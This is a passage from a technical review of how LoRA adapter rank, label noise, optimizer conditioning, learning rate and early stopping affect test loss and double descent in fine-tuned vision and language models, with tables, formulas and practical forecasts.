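The frozen mistakes $e$ appear alongside the label noise $s^2$. A copied weight that is slightly wrong shifts the training answers, and training adjusts the free weights to compensate. This does the most damage near the threshold. With 20 examples, the first factor is 2.1 at 10 free weights and 4.8 at 15. Far beyond the threshold, at 100 free weights, the corresponding factor is only 1.25. The peak can therefore still be high with clean target labels if the frozen weights are poor.

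The error $e$ has its own peak where the source model has about as many free weights as source examples, because the source model's solution is unstable there. Copying that solution passes the instability to the target model. Test error on the target task therefore shows double descent in the size of each model.

Good copied weights can also replace extra capacity. In one case with 120 weights and moderately related tasks, a model with 70 free and 48 copied weights had the same test error as one with 112 free weights and none copied. When the tasks were very different, copying raised the test error. Dar and Baraniuk also found that a less closely related source task is sometimes better. Its true weights can be smaller, which makes the copied weights less variable, and this can outweigh their larger bias.

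In this setup, the free weights start from zero and receive nothing from pretraining, so a large model loses part of the signal $f$. A LoRA adapter starts from the pretrained function and loses only part of the correction it would need. The regression model with starting error $D$ describes LoRA better. A follow-up, *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose* (2021), uses the source weights while learning the target weights, but its method assumes that the statistical relation between the two tasks is known, which it isn't for a language model and a new dataset.

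Experiments on deep networks support parts of this theory. *Frozen Overparameterization* (2022) studied transfer to noisy image labels, including CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels wrong. Double descent required noise only in the target labels, but it also required a large enough target dataset. This may be because a pretrained network fits a small dataset so easily that even the smallest network tested is past the threshold. At a fixed point in training, test error also showed double descent as the number of frozen layers varied, much like the curve Ma found by varying the number of blocks trained in dense fine-tuning.

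### How many directions a small dataset can determine

*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) also treats frozen mistakes as noise, this time in an attention model. The model is a single attention layer that represents each token with $d$ numbers. Pretraining learns a large matrix that determines how tokens attend to one another. Fine-tuning then adds a rank-1 correction and penalizes large weights.

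In a linear version of attention, pretraining affects fine-tuning only through the effective noise, which equals the noise in the data plus the squared distance between the pretrained matrix and the true one. Better pretraining lowers the effective noise, and in every plotted case, lower effective noise meant lower test error after fine-tuning. With softmax attention, which language models use, the effective noise still accounted for most of pretraining's effect.

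In this theory, a single direction has $d$ unknown numbers and can be learned from about $d$ examples, up to a constant factor. The pretrained matrix has on the order of $d^2$ unknowns and needs on the order of $d^2$ examples. A rank-1 adapter trained on about $d$ examples can therefore learn its own direction but cannot correct errors in the pretrained matrix.

The number of training examples per unknown is not a reliable guide to the best rank for a correction. A dense correction, which has no limit on its rank, has $d^2$ unknowns. That is about 37,000 for DeiT-Tiny ($d = 192$) and 13 million for Qwen2.5-7B ($d = 3{,}584$). Both models trained on only 5,000 examples, too few to determine that many unknowns, so a small rank might be expected to work best. But dense fine-tuning had the lowest test loss for Qwen, where the shortage of examples is much greater. A dense correction can still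 work well if the useful part of it lies in a few strong directions that even a small dataset determines.

Duranthon and colleagues derive results only for rank 1, so their theory does not predict how test loss changes with rank. In their main comparison, the adapter lowered test error relative to the frozen model, unlike in the unpenalized regression model. This suggests that regularization can prevent fine-tuning from making a good pretrained model worse.

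The best pretrained model to start from can also depend on whether the goal is to recover the true direction or to reduce test error. When fine-tuning reuses sequences from pretraining, a model that has memorized them makes almost no errors on them, so the effective noise nearly vanishes and the adapter recovers the true direction more accurately. Test error is still worse, because the model's pretrained matrix performs poorly on new sequences.

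### A better pretrained model can adapt more slowly

The formulas above describe the model at the end of training. A good starting point can also make that final state harder to reach, according to *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026). They studied a rank-1 adapter on a model whose pretrained direction already matches the target direction but has strength $\mu$ between 0 and 1, where 1 would be a perfect answer. Training uses each example only once.

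The adapter's direction and strength have to grow together from near zero. In the linear case, the signal that drives this growth is proportional to $1-\mu$, where $\mu$ is the part of the answer the pretrained model already has. The closer the pretrained model is to the target, the weaker the signal and the longer the adapter stays near its starting point. The formula implies that it stays there about 21 times as long at $\mu=0.9$ as at $\mu=0.5$. A pretrained model further from the target therefore reaches the exact answer sooner, although its error is higher at first.

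Fine-tuning reversed the ranking of two checkpoints in small vision transformers trained on one image task and adapted to another. The later checkpoint was more accurate at recognizing letters, at 93.3% against 91.1%, but less accurate after 100 epochs of LoRA training on pictures of clothing, at 77.5% against 80.2%. The same reversal occurred when models were trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to photographs of house numbers.

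Slow adaptation does not fully explain these gaps. The gap on clothing was 2.7 percentage points after 20 passes and 2.8 after 100, and the gap on house numbers widened. If the later checkpoints were only slower to adapt, they should have started catching up. They may have become so specialized in the first task that they were a worse starting point for the second. If so, pretraining accuracy is a poor substitute for the starting error $D$, which depends on the new task.

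In a rank sweep, the slowdown means a small adapter may stay close to the pretrained model partly because it has not trained long enough to move away. Staying close could help when labels are noisy. Nwemadji and colleagues found in two-layer networks that the pretrained weights control the length of the early phase, while rank mainly affects the final loss. But they never repeat a training example, so their results cannot show what happens when an adapter memorizes wrong labels.

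### The same possible corrections, different results

None of this explains why a full-rank adapter and dense fine-tuning give different results, since both start from the same pretrained weights. On DeiT-Tiny, the adapter's test loss was 0.092 nats higher than dense fine-tuning's on three shared seeds. Dense fine-tuning also trained some bias terms, but Ma shows that a full-rank correction can reproduce any change to them. It can do so because the normalization step before each adapted matrix gives the matrix's inputs a fixed linear relation, which the correction can use as a constant.

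The adapter's correction had 1.3 times the Frobenius norm of the other method's but a lower stable rank, so it was concentrated in fewer directions.

The algebra of a training step suggests how this can happen. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes a dense matrix by $-\eta G$. If $A$ is fixed and only $B$ changes, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$, and the product $BA$ changes by

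$$-\eta\, G A^\top A .$$

The factor $A^\top A$ scales the step by the square of each singular value of $A$. If the largest singular value is 5 times the smallest (a condition number of 5), equal gradients can produce a step 25 times as long in one direction as in another. The correction that training reaches can therefore depend on $A$, even when $A$ does not limit what the adapter can express.

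Rushka and Klabjan (2026), in *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA*, worked out a case where this factor determines the answer completely. Their loss depends only on the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so countless matrices reduce it to zero. Dense training ends at a multiple of the identity matrix. LoRA ends at a multiple of $A_0^\top A_0$, where $A_0$ is the random matrix it started with. For a matrix of width $d$, the expected squared distance between the two solutions, relative to the squared size of the dense one, is

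$$\frac{d^2+d-2}{dr+2}.$$

With $d=100$, this is 99 at rank 1, 10.1 at rank 10 and still 1.02 at rank 99. Both methods have zero training loss throughout. The example shows that LoRA's solution can still differ from the dense solution when the rank is almost at its limit, but without test data it doesn't show which solution is better.

### Freezing one factor

To test whether this affects real networks, Ma froze $A$ and trained only $B$. At full rank or above, $BA$ can still equal any correction if $A$ has full rank. In the simplest version, $A$ is orthonormal, so all its singular values are equal and it doesn't stretch the step in any direction.

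With this change, the full-rank adapter on DeiT-Tiny ended 0.012 nats above dense fine-tuning, compared with 0.092 for ordinary LoRA. At twice full rank, it ended 0.005 nats below dense fine-tuning. Training $B$ alone also involves fewer weights than training both matrices. At full rank, $B$ has as many weights as the dense matrix.

Ma then varied the condition number at twice full rank while keeping the overall size of $A$ constant. The table gives test losses in nats.

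| Training method at rank 384 | Condition number of $A$ | DeiT-Tiny | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fine-tuning, for reference | none | 1.977 | 1.810 |
| Ordinary LoRA | varies | 2.019 | 1.848 |
| $A$ frozen, $B$ trained | 1 | 1.972 | 1.807 |
| $A$ frozen, $B$ trained | 3 | 2.006 | 1.839 |
| $A$ frozen, $B$ trained | 5 | 2.037 | 1.863 |
| $A$ frozen, correction optimized directly | 1 | 1.979 | 1.811 |
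| $A$ frozen, correction optimized directly | 5 | 1.979 | 1.811 |

Raising the condition number from 1 to 5 increased test loss by 0.065 nats on DeiT-Tiny and 0.055 on ViT-Tiny. On DeiT-Tiny, the stable rank of the correction fell from 26.3 to 19.9. The adapters could express the same corrections in every case, so capacity cannot explain the difference.

The last two rows are a test of whether the optimizer, AdamW, is responsible. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients, which it normally keeps for the entries of $B$. Ma instead kept them for the entries of the correction $\Delta W = BA$, computed the step AdamW would take there, and changed $B$ to produce exactly that step. The condition number then made a difference of less than 0.001 nats on both networks.

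The close match with dense fine-tuning in these rows is largely expected, because optimizing the correction directly is almost the same as dense fine-tuning. The main difference is that weight decay pulls only the correction toward zero, not the whole matrix. The disappearance of the condition number's effect is more informative, because it confirms that the condition number acts through the optimizer's steps. The method is not a practical replacement for LoRA, since its running averages take as much memory as those for the full matrix.

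Every run in the table used the same learning rate. An uneven $A$ makes steps shorter in some directions and longer in others, so the best learning rate may change with the condition number. Tuning it might recover part of the 0.065 nats, although no single learning rate can make the steps even.

Freezing $A$ lowered DeiT-Tiny's test loss by 0.025 to 0.072 nats at the tested ranks between 1 and parity (the rank at which an adapter has as many weights as the full matrix), and ViT-Tiny's by 0.052 nats. But at rank 128, both models still had a higher test loss than with dense fine-tuning, even with $A$ frozen. An adapter of that rank cannot represent every possible weight update, so better optimization steps may not be enough to close the gap.

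### Attempts to find a single cause

In ordinary LoRA, $A$ and $B$ train together, and the condition number of $A$ ranged from 2.8 to 12.2 at ranks from 24 to 128. If the unevenness of $A$'s singular values caused the gap between LoRA and dense fine-tuning, holding the condition number at 1 should close the gap. Ma tried this in two ways.

The first method replaced $A$ after every step with the nearest matrix whose singular values were all 1. At full rank, this closed 98% of the gap and roughly doubled the stable rank of the correction. But changing $A$ without adjusting $B$ also changed their product by about 5% at each step, as much as the optimizer's own step did, and the improvement could have come from that disturbance.

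The second method made the same replacement but adjusted $B$ to keep its product with $A$ unchanged. The condition number was again 1, yet test loss rose to 2.357 nats, 0.380 above dense fine-tuning and much worse than ordinary LoRA. This control was also flawed, because AdamW's running averages still referred to the old $A$ and $B$, so its next steps may have been badly scaled. The two results cannot separate the benefit of an even $A$ from the effects of the disturbance and the outdated averages, but they show that the condition number alone is not a sufficient explanation.

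Stable rank did not explain the gap any better. When a penalty brought the full-rank adapter's stable rank close to that of dense fine-tuning, the adapter's test loss was still 0.070 nats higher. Weight decay acts on $A$ and $B$ in LoRA but on the full matrix in dense fine-tuning. This difference is not the main cause either, because a gap of about 0.08 nats remained when Ma turned weight decay off.

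The learning rate accounts for more of the gap. When each method used its own best learning rate, the full-rank gap on DeiT-Tiny fell from about 0.09 to 0.04 nats. This leaves a smaller difference to explain in the frozen-factor experiments than their results at a shared learning rate suggest.

### Why test loss can fall beyond full rank

The condition number may also help explain why DeiT-Tiny's test loss kept falling after full rank, where the adapter gains no new corrections. LoRA starts with a random $A$. For a large random matrix with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, the condition number is close to

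$$\frac{\sqrt d+\sqrt r}{|\sqrt d-\sqrt r|}.$$

With $d=192$, the condition number at initialization is about 2.1 at rank 24, 3.7 at rank 64 and 9.9 at rank 128. These values are slightly below the range that Ma measured in ordinary LoRA, so training seems to preserve much of the initial unevenness. The condition number becomes very large near full rank, for the same reason that singular values become tiny at $p=n$ in regression. Beyond full rank it falls again, to 5.8 at rank 384, 3.7 at rank 576 and 3.0 at rank 768. Test loss also fell over these ranks.

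In the frozen-factor results, lowering the condition number from 5 to 3 reduced test loss by 0.031 nats, which suggests that a change of this size matters. But $A$ also gets larger as rows are added, so each step in $B$ moves the correction further. A higher rank therefore acts partly like a higher learning rate, which is consistent with the second descent being much smaller when learning rates are tuned separately.

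The condition number cannot explain the whole curve. It is the same for a random $A$ at ranks 64 and 576, yet test loss was 0.119 nats higher at rank 64. Between rank 64 and full rank, the condition number rises steeply while test loss falls slightly. As rank increases over that range, the adapter can also make new corrections, which may lower the loss more than the less even steps raise it.

Ma ran the frozen-factor experiments only on DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Tiny, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism operates in language models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the full-rank adapter also had a much lower stable rank and a higher test loss than dense fine-tuning. Training Qwen with a frozen, orthonormal $A$ at full rank would test the mechanism directly. If the optimizer's uneven steps cause the gap, most of it should disappear.

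## Predicting whether more capacity will help or harm

People fine-tuning a model have to choose an adapter's rank before seeing how test error changes with rank. Theorists have proposed formulas for the best rank, but these describe only the part of the test-error curve before its peak. Measuring how well an adapter fits its training labels is more useful, but it doesn't help compare ranks once every adapter fits all the labels.

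### Formulas for the best rank

Steele derives a best rank for noisy data by adding up sources of error. A small adapter cannot express the whole correction that a task needs. Steele assumes that this approximation error shrinks as $r^{-2a}$, where a larger $a$ means that fewer directions are enough. A larger adapter has more weights to estimate from the same data, which adds an error proportional to $rd/n$ for a matrix of width $d$ and $n$ examples. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, memorizing them adds another error proportional to $\eta rd/n$. With constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, the total is

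$$E(r) = C_1\,r^{-2a} + C_2\,(1+\eta)\,\frac{rd}{n},$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$r^* = \left(\frac{2a\,C_1\,n}{C_2\,(1+\eta)\,d}\right)^{1/(2a+1)} .$$

Steele considers values of $a$ between 1 and 2 common for language and vision tasks. At $a=1$ the exponent is one third, so the best rank doubles when there is eight times as much data. Label noise has little effect on the best rank. Raising the share of wrong labels from zero to 60% would lower a best rank of 8 to about 6.8.

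Steele says the best rank on noisy AG News articles, about 8, is consistent with the formula. But the formula's constants are unknown, so a single best rank cannot test it. A test would repeat the sweep with different amounts of data or noise and check whether the best rank changes as predicted. In Ma's sweeps, rank 1 was best at every noise level, which fits a weak dependence on noise, but it was also the lowest rank available. Steele suggests estimating $a$ from validation results at several ranks, but this requires running much of the sweep the formula was supposed to replace.

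*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) assumes that the ideal correction has a definite rank $r_0$. When the adapter's rank $r$ is below $r_0$, the error comes mainly from the directions the adapter leaves out. When $r$ is above $r_0$, the error grows in proportion to $rd/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, because an adapter trained only to minimize training loss fits noise in its spare directions. In one example with $d=512$, $n=10{,}000$ and $r_0=8$, the predicted error is 2.20 at rank 4, 0.41 at rank 8 and 3.28 at rank 64.

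How much excess rank increases the error depends on how the correction is estimated. Arunan J also analyses a method that penalizes the sum of the correction's singular values before cutting it down to rank $r$. Its error stays near $r_0d/n$ however large $r$ is. In a simulation with a true rank of 4, raising the rank from 4 to 32 increased the error from 0.334 to 1.831 without the penalty. With the penalty, the error stayed at 0.265. As in ridge regression, good regularization prevents most of the increase in error from extra capacity.

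The paper also gives a lower bound, proportional to $rd/n$, for every method that outputs a correction of rank at most $r$. This bound contradicts the paper's result for the penalized method when $r$ is much larger than $r_0$, so it can only hold when $r$ and $r_0$ are similar.

### Why these formulas cannot predict a second descent

In both formulas, one source of error shrinks with rank and the others grow. Steele's total is a convex function of $r$, so whatever the constants, it has a single minimum and keeps rising after it.

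In linear regression, the error from noise falls again past the threshold because the minimum-norm fit spreads the noise over more features. This second descent depends on which of the many exact fits training selects. The term $rd/n$ omits that choice because it counts only the numbers training has to estimate.

Arunan J's simulation is not evidence against a peak, because it leaves out the step that causes one, which is dividing by a small singular value. Its error rose smoothly even though a 64 × 64 correction at rank 32 has 3,072 degrees of freedom, more than the 2,000 examples. The simulation averaged the inputs weighted by their answers and kept the strongest $r$ directions of the result, rather than fitting the data by least squares. In the notation of ordinary regression, this uses $X^\top y/n$ in place of $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, which removes the division.

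The formulas also fail on Qwen2.5-7B. In Ma's sweep, test loss fell between ranks 64 and 1,792, even though $rd/n$ grew 28-fold. The formulas can at most guide a choice among ranks too small to fit the training labels.

Zhang and colleagues derive a different kind of threshold, for the rank at which training can reliably find the best penalized training loss. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be lower and upper bounds on how sharply the training loss curves along low-rank directions. Their condition simplifies to

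$$\frac{r}{r_0} > \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}-1\right)^2 ,$$

where $r_0$ is now the rank of the best penalized solution. If the sharpest curvature is three times the gentlest, an adapter needs more than four times the rank of that solution. If it is ten times the gentlest, it needs more than 81 times. Above this rank, training has no poor local minimum to get stuck in.

That is useful when the aim is to fit the training data well. If some labels are wrong, however, the user may want to avoid the best fit. The condition can also fail on small datasets, where some low-rank change to the weights may leave every training prediction the same. In that case, $\alpha$ is zero and no finite rank satisfies the condition.

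### Signals during a run

Wrong labels usually take longer to learn than correct ones. Steele trained a rank-8 adapter on AG News with 30% noise and tracked the two groups separately. Loss on the correctly labelled examples fell quickly, while loss on the mislabelled ones levelled off at first and fell later. In Steele's linearized theory, memorization starts after a time of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\sigma_r}\ln\frac{1}{\eta},$$

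where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the weakest clean pattern the adapter can learn. All else being equal, memorization would start 2.5 times sooner with 40% noise than with 10%.

Steele observed that larger adapters memorized sooner, whereas the formula predicts that they memorize later. A larger adapter can learn weaker patterns, so $\sigma_r$ falls with rank, and a lower $\sigma_r$ delays memorization in the formula. The observation is a better guide than the formula, so there is less time to stop training a large adapter before it memorizes.

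Training accuracy shows roughly when a model starts to fit wrong labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that has learned only the real pattern should match about 80% of them, so a higher figure means that it has begun to fit the wrong ones. As a check on this rule, the table compares training accuracy in Ma's sweeps at the pre-peak minimum and at the next rank tested, with ranks in brackets.

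| Model | Correct labels | Accuracy at the minimum | Accuracy at the next rank | Rise in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80% | 75.3% (8) | 81.3% (64) | 0.010 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 80% | 74.6% (1) | 81.5% (4) | 0.069 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 80.7% (1) | 89.8% (8) | 0.019 |
| ViT-Tiny | 80% | 83.9% (1) | 100% (24) | 0.362 |
| DeiT-Tiny, human errors | about 60% | 72.7% (1) | 89.1% (8) | 0.170 |
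| Swin-Tiny | 80% | 99.2% (1) | 100% (96) | 0.025 |

The rule works well for the first three models and roughly for ViT-Tiny. It would have given a false alarm in the last two rows, where the rank-1 adapter had already fitted many wrong labels but still had a lower test loss than the output layer alone. Human errors may partly follow patterns, such as confusing similar animals, and an adapter can learn these patterns without memorizing individual images.

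Training loss carries similar information, and in Ma's runs it tracked test loss more closely than rank did. It is most useful before the adapter has fitted all its labels. Ma also grouped the runs that had fitted all their labels by experiment and training schedule, and in six of the eight groups, higher rank went with lower test loss. Extra capacity therefore tends to raise test loss while it helps the adapter memorize more labels, and may lower it slightly once the adapter has memorized them all.

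Using training accuracy this way requires knowing how many labels are wrong. Steele proposes finding them by training two adapters, of ranks 4 and 16, and flagging examples that the larger one fits much better. On AG News with 30% noise, 91% of the flagged examples were mislabelled, and the method found 91% of all mislabelled examples. On CIFAR-10, these figures were lower, at about 72% and 60%. The method still needs some checked labels, because Steele sets its cutoff from an estimated noise rate or by validation. Checking a few hundred randomly chosen examples by hand would give the noise rate more directly.

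The drift in stable rank that Awofeso and colleagues observed is a less practical signal. It becomes harmful at different points for different tasks and models, so a user would have to find that point by watching validation accuracy anyway.

### Stopping early at each rank

If memorization comes late, stopping training early enough should make the choice of rank less important. Ma tested this on DeiT-Tiny by trying four learning rates and two strengths of weight decay at each rank. Ma used a validation set of 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose the best settings and when to stop each 80-pass run, then repeated the winning settings on three new seeds. The last column gives the test loss from the main sweep, where every rank had the same settings and trained for 40 passes.

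| Rank | Passes before stopping | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test loss after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 67% | 1.512 | 1.571 |
| 8 | 10 | 70% | 1.531 | 1.743 |
| 24 | 4 | 75% | 1.539 | 2.001 |
| 64 | 3 | 86% | 1.597 | 2.102 |
| 192 | 3 | 86% | 1.657 | 2.069 |
| 384 | 3 | 94% | 1.672 | 2.019 |

Tuning and early stopping lowered the test loss by about 0.5 nats at rank 64 but by only 0.06 at rank 1. The resulting losses for ranks 1 to 24 were within 0.03 nats of one another, so choosing a rank several times too large does little harm if training stops at the right time.

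The peak disappeared because no chosen run had reached interpolation. Test loss rose steadily with rank, and rank 1 was still best on every new seed. These results don't show how well a large adapter does after fitting all its labels. They also don't include dense fine-tuning, so they can't show whether early stopping closes the gap between dense fine-tuning and LoRA.

Larger adapters are harder to stop at the right time. At rank 64 and above, the best stopping point came after about three passes, or roughly 230 steps, and the chosen models may already have fitted some wrong labels. Ma recorded training accuracy only every five passes, so the figures in the table can be up to three passes away from the stopping point. The method also requires clean validation labels. This experiment used one for every five training examples, and a user with that many might prefer to train on some of them.

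### Rank sweeps without added noise

Most users do not add wrong labels on purpose, so sweeps on ordinary datasets are closer to their situation. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, general knowledge and medical questions. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) taught models to follow a company procedure, such as booking a trip, over a whole conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5. Arunan J trained DistilBERT and RoBERTa to judge whether film reviews were positive.

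| Sweep | Training examples | Ranks | Result as rank rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arunan J, DistilBERT | 500 | 1–128 | Loss 0.403, lowest 0.385 at rank 8, then 0.519 |
| Arunan J, RoBERTa | 500 | 1–128 | Loss 0.440, lowest 0.271 at rank 32, then 0.642 |
| Dennis and colleagues, travel booking | 1,912 | 16–128 | Task score 2.50, highest 2.54 at rank 32, then 2.10 |
| Dennis and colleagues, insurance claims | 2,700 | 32 and 128 | Task score 1.90, then 2.10 |
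| Dennis and colleagues, software support | 6,264 | 32 and 128 | Task score 3.99, then 4.14 |
| Rathore and colleagues, mathematics (Qwen) | 7,473 | 8–128 | Accuracy 66.9%, highest 75.0% at rank 64, then 70.1% |
| Rathore and colleagues, general knowledge (Qwen) | 99,842 | 8–128 | Accuracy between 65.5% and 66.2% throughout |

The amount of information an adapter has to absorb is a better guide to when a low rank will underfit than the number of examples alone. Thinking Machines estimates this from the rules of thumb that memorizing text takes roughly 1 bit per token and a network can store about 2 bits per weight. By this estimate, the 3 million weights of a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could memorize about 6 million tokens. The estimate overstates the rank a task needs, because learning a general skill takes less information than memorizing every example.

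One result matches the estimate closely. Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, fine-tuned a model to write clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above did not. At about 1,000 output tokens per example, 30,000 examples contain 30 million tokens, enough by the estimate to fill 15 million weights. That corresponds to rank 5 on a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The estimate is rough, so the close match may be luck.

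Low-rank adapters may have done worse on mathematics because they learned too slowly. Rathore and colleagues used the same learning rate and scaling factor at every rank, so a rank-64 adapter changed the model's output about eight times as much per step as a rank-8 one. A lack of storage capacity probably does not explain the difference. If a worked solution takes 200 tokens, the whole training set holds about 1.5 million bits. The rank-8 adapter had about 5 million weights, which should be enough to store that even at the lowest storage rate Tan and colleagues measured for attention adapters on a trained model.

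Rank makes little difference once an adapter has enough capacity and trains well. The general-knowledge results are one example. A more extreme one is reinforcement learning, where the model receives a reward for correct answers, which carries about 1 bit of information per attempt. Thinking Machines found that a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning when trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provide at most 320,000 bits.

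The evidence that high ranks hurt on clean data is weaker than it looks. RoBERTa's loss more than doubled between ranks 32 and 128, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 64.8%. Results got worse with all seven seeds, so this was not chance. But Arunan J used one learning rate and a constant scaling factor, as did Rathore and colleagues and Dennis and colleagues. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the best learning rate at rank 128 is half that at rank 32. RoBERTa also trained for fewer than 100 steps, and its results at rank 128 varied widely between seeds. Unstable training is at least as plausible an explanation as overfitting.

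Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate for each rank and found no comparable harm. But it made only one pass over the data in each run, so we can't tell from its results whether a well-tuned large adapter does worse after many passes over a small, clean dataset. Ma's sweep on clean CIFAR-100 labels is closer to that case, and test loss rose with rank, but the sweep again used the same learning rate for every rank.

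On the travel-booking task, scores fell from 2.54 at rank 32 to 2.10 at rank 128, yet full fine-tuning scored 4.11. This could be the middle of a double descent curve, with the recovery somewhere above rank 128, but the other two tasks showed no decline. The rank-32 adapter also had a lower loss on held-out conversations than full fine-tuning (0.81 against 0.89 nats per token), although it followed the procedure much less well. Part of the gap in scores may come from when training stopped. Dennis and colleagues selected the full fine-tuning checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, but they list 20 passes for the adapters, whose loss was lowest after three.

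Fine-tuning on clean data can also make a model worse at every capacity. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B solved 81.7% of the mathematics problems. After fine-tuning on the training solutions, it solved 65.4% to 71.1% with adapters and 56.3% with full fine-tuning. The original model is therefore worth testing before any comparison of adapter ranks.

### Four forecasts

A company might plan to train Llama-3.1-8B for one pass on 200,000 clean examples with 500-token answers. The answers contain 100 million tokens, which would fill about 50 million weights, or a rank of 17. Rank 1 should keep up with full fine-tuning at first and then fall behind. Rank 32 should stay close to full fine-tuning throughout, and rank 256 should neither help nor harm much if the company adjusts the learning rate. The exact rank is uncertain, but a peak is very unlikely because the model sees each example only once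 and has little chance to memorize it.

The company with 5,000 hurriedly labelled customer messages faces the opposite case if it trains until the model fits every label. As adapter rank increases from a small value, test loss should rise to a peak near the rank where training accuracy reaches 99%, then fall. Nobody can yet predict whether it will fall below the small adapter's loss. It did for Qwen2.5-7B and DeiT-Small but not for DeiT-Tiny or ViT-Tiny. The company can still avoid the worst ranks by training only a rank-1 adapter and a dense model. In all four networks, one of these two had a lower test loss than every adapter tested between the peak and parity. The GPT-2 results are a reason to try rank 8 as well.

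If the same company stops each run at its lowest validation loss, it should see no peak. Results should differ little between ranks, with small adapters slightly ahead, and the largest adapters should reach their best point within a few passes. This forecast is based only on DeiT-Tiny. It is less certain for a model like Qwen2.5-7B, where dense fine-tuning beat the small adapters even after fitting every wrong label. Stopping early might increase dense fine-tuning's advantage.

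If pretraining covered little of what the task requires, perhaps because the messages are in a language that was rare in the pretraining data, a small adapter is more likely to underfit and extra capacity can help more. But extra capacity can still raise the error if the labels are noisy. In the regression example with a starting error of 4, full capacity lowered the error when the noise variance was 1, but would raise it to 4.16 if the variance were 5. This forecast is the least certain of the four, because Ma's experiment with corrupted weights confirmed the higher peak but not the deeper second descent. Comparing a model that trains only the output layer with a dense model trained to exact fit would show whether full capacity helps or harms in the company's case.

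### What to measure in a sweep

Thinking Machines says that accurate forecasts of when LoRA will match full fine-tuning are not yet possible, so a user with an unfamiliar task still needs a few runs. To locate them on the curve, a sweep should record:

1. Training accuracy and training loss at the end of each run, along with an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
2. Test loss and test accuracy on correctly labelled examples, since the two can favour different ranks.
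3. The result of training only the output layer, and of dense fine-tuning on the same matrices, with the same data and seeds.
4. At least two ranks beyond the first one that reaches 99% training accuracy, including one at or above full rank if the model is small enough.
5. A learning rate chosen separately for each rank on some seeds and scored on others.

With these measurements, the position on the curve is usually clear:

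| Training accuracy | Test loss as rank rises | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Below the share of correct labels | Falling | Before the pre-peak minimum, where more rank helps |
| Between that share and 99% | Rising | On the way up, with or without a peak ahead |
| Above 99% | Rising | Just before the peak, or in a final ascent |
| Above 99% | Falling | In the second descent |

The third row is the hardest to interpret, because DeiT-Tiny's test loss later fell and Swin-Tiny's did not. A user who sees test loss rising above 99% should try a rank two to four times as large, with its own learning rate, before deciding whether to increase or decrease the rank.
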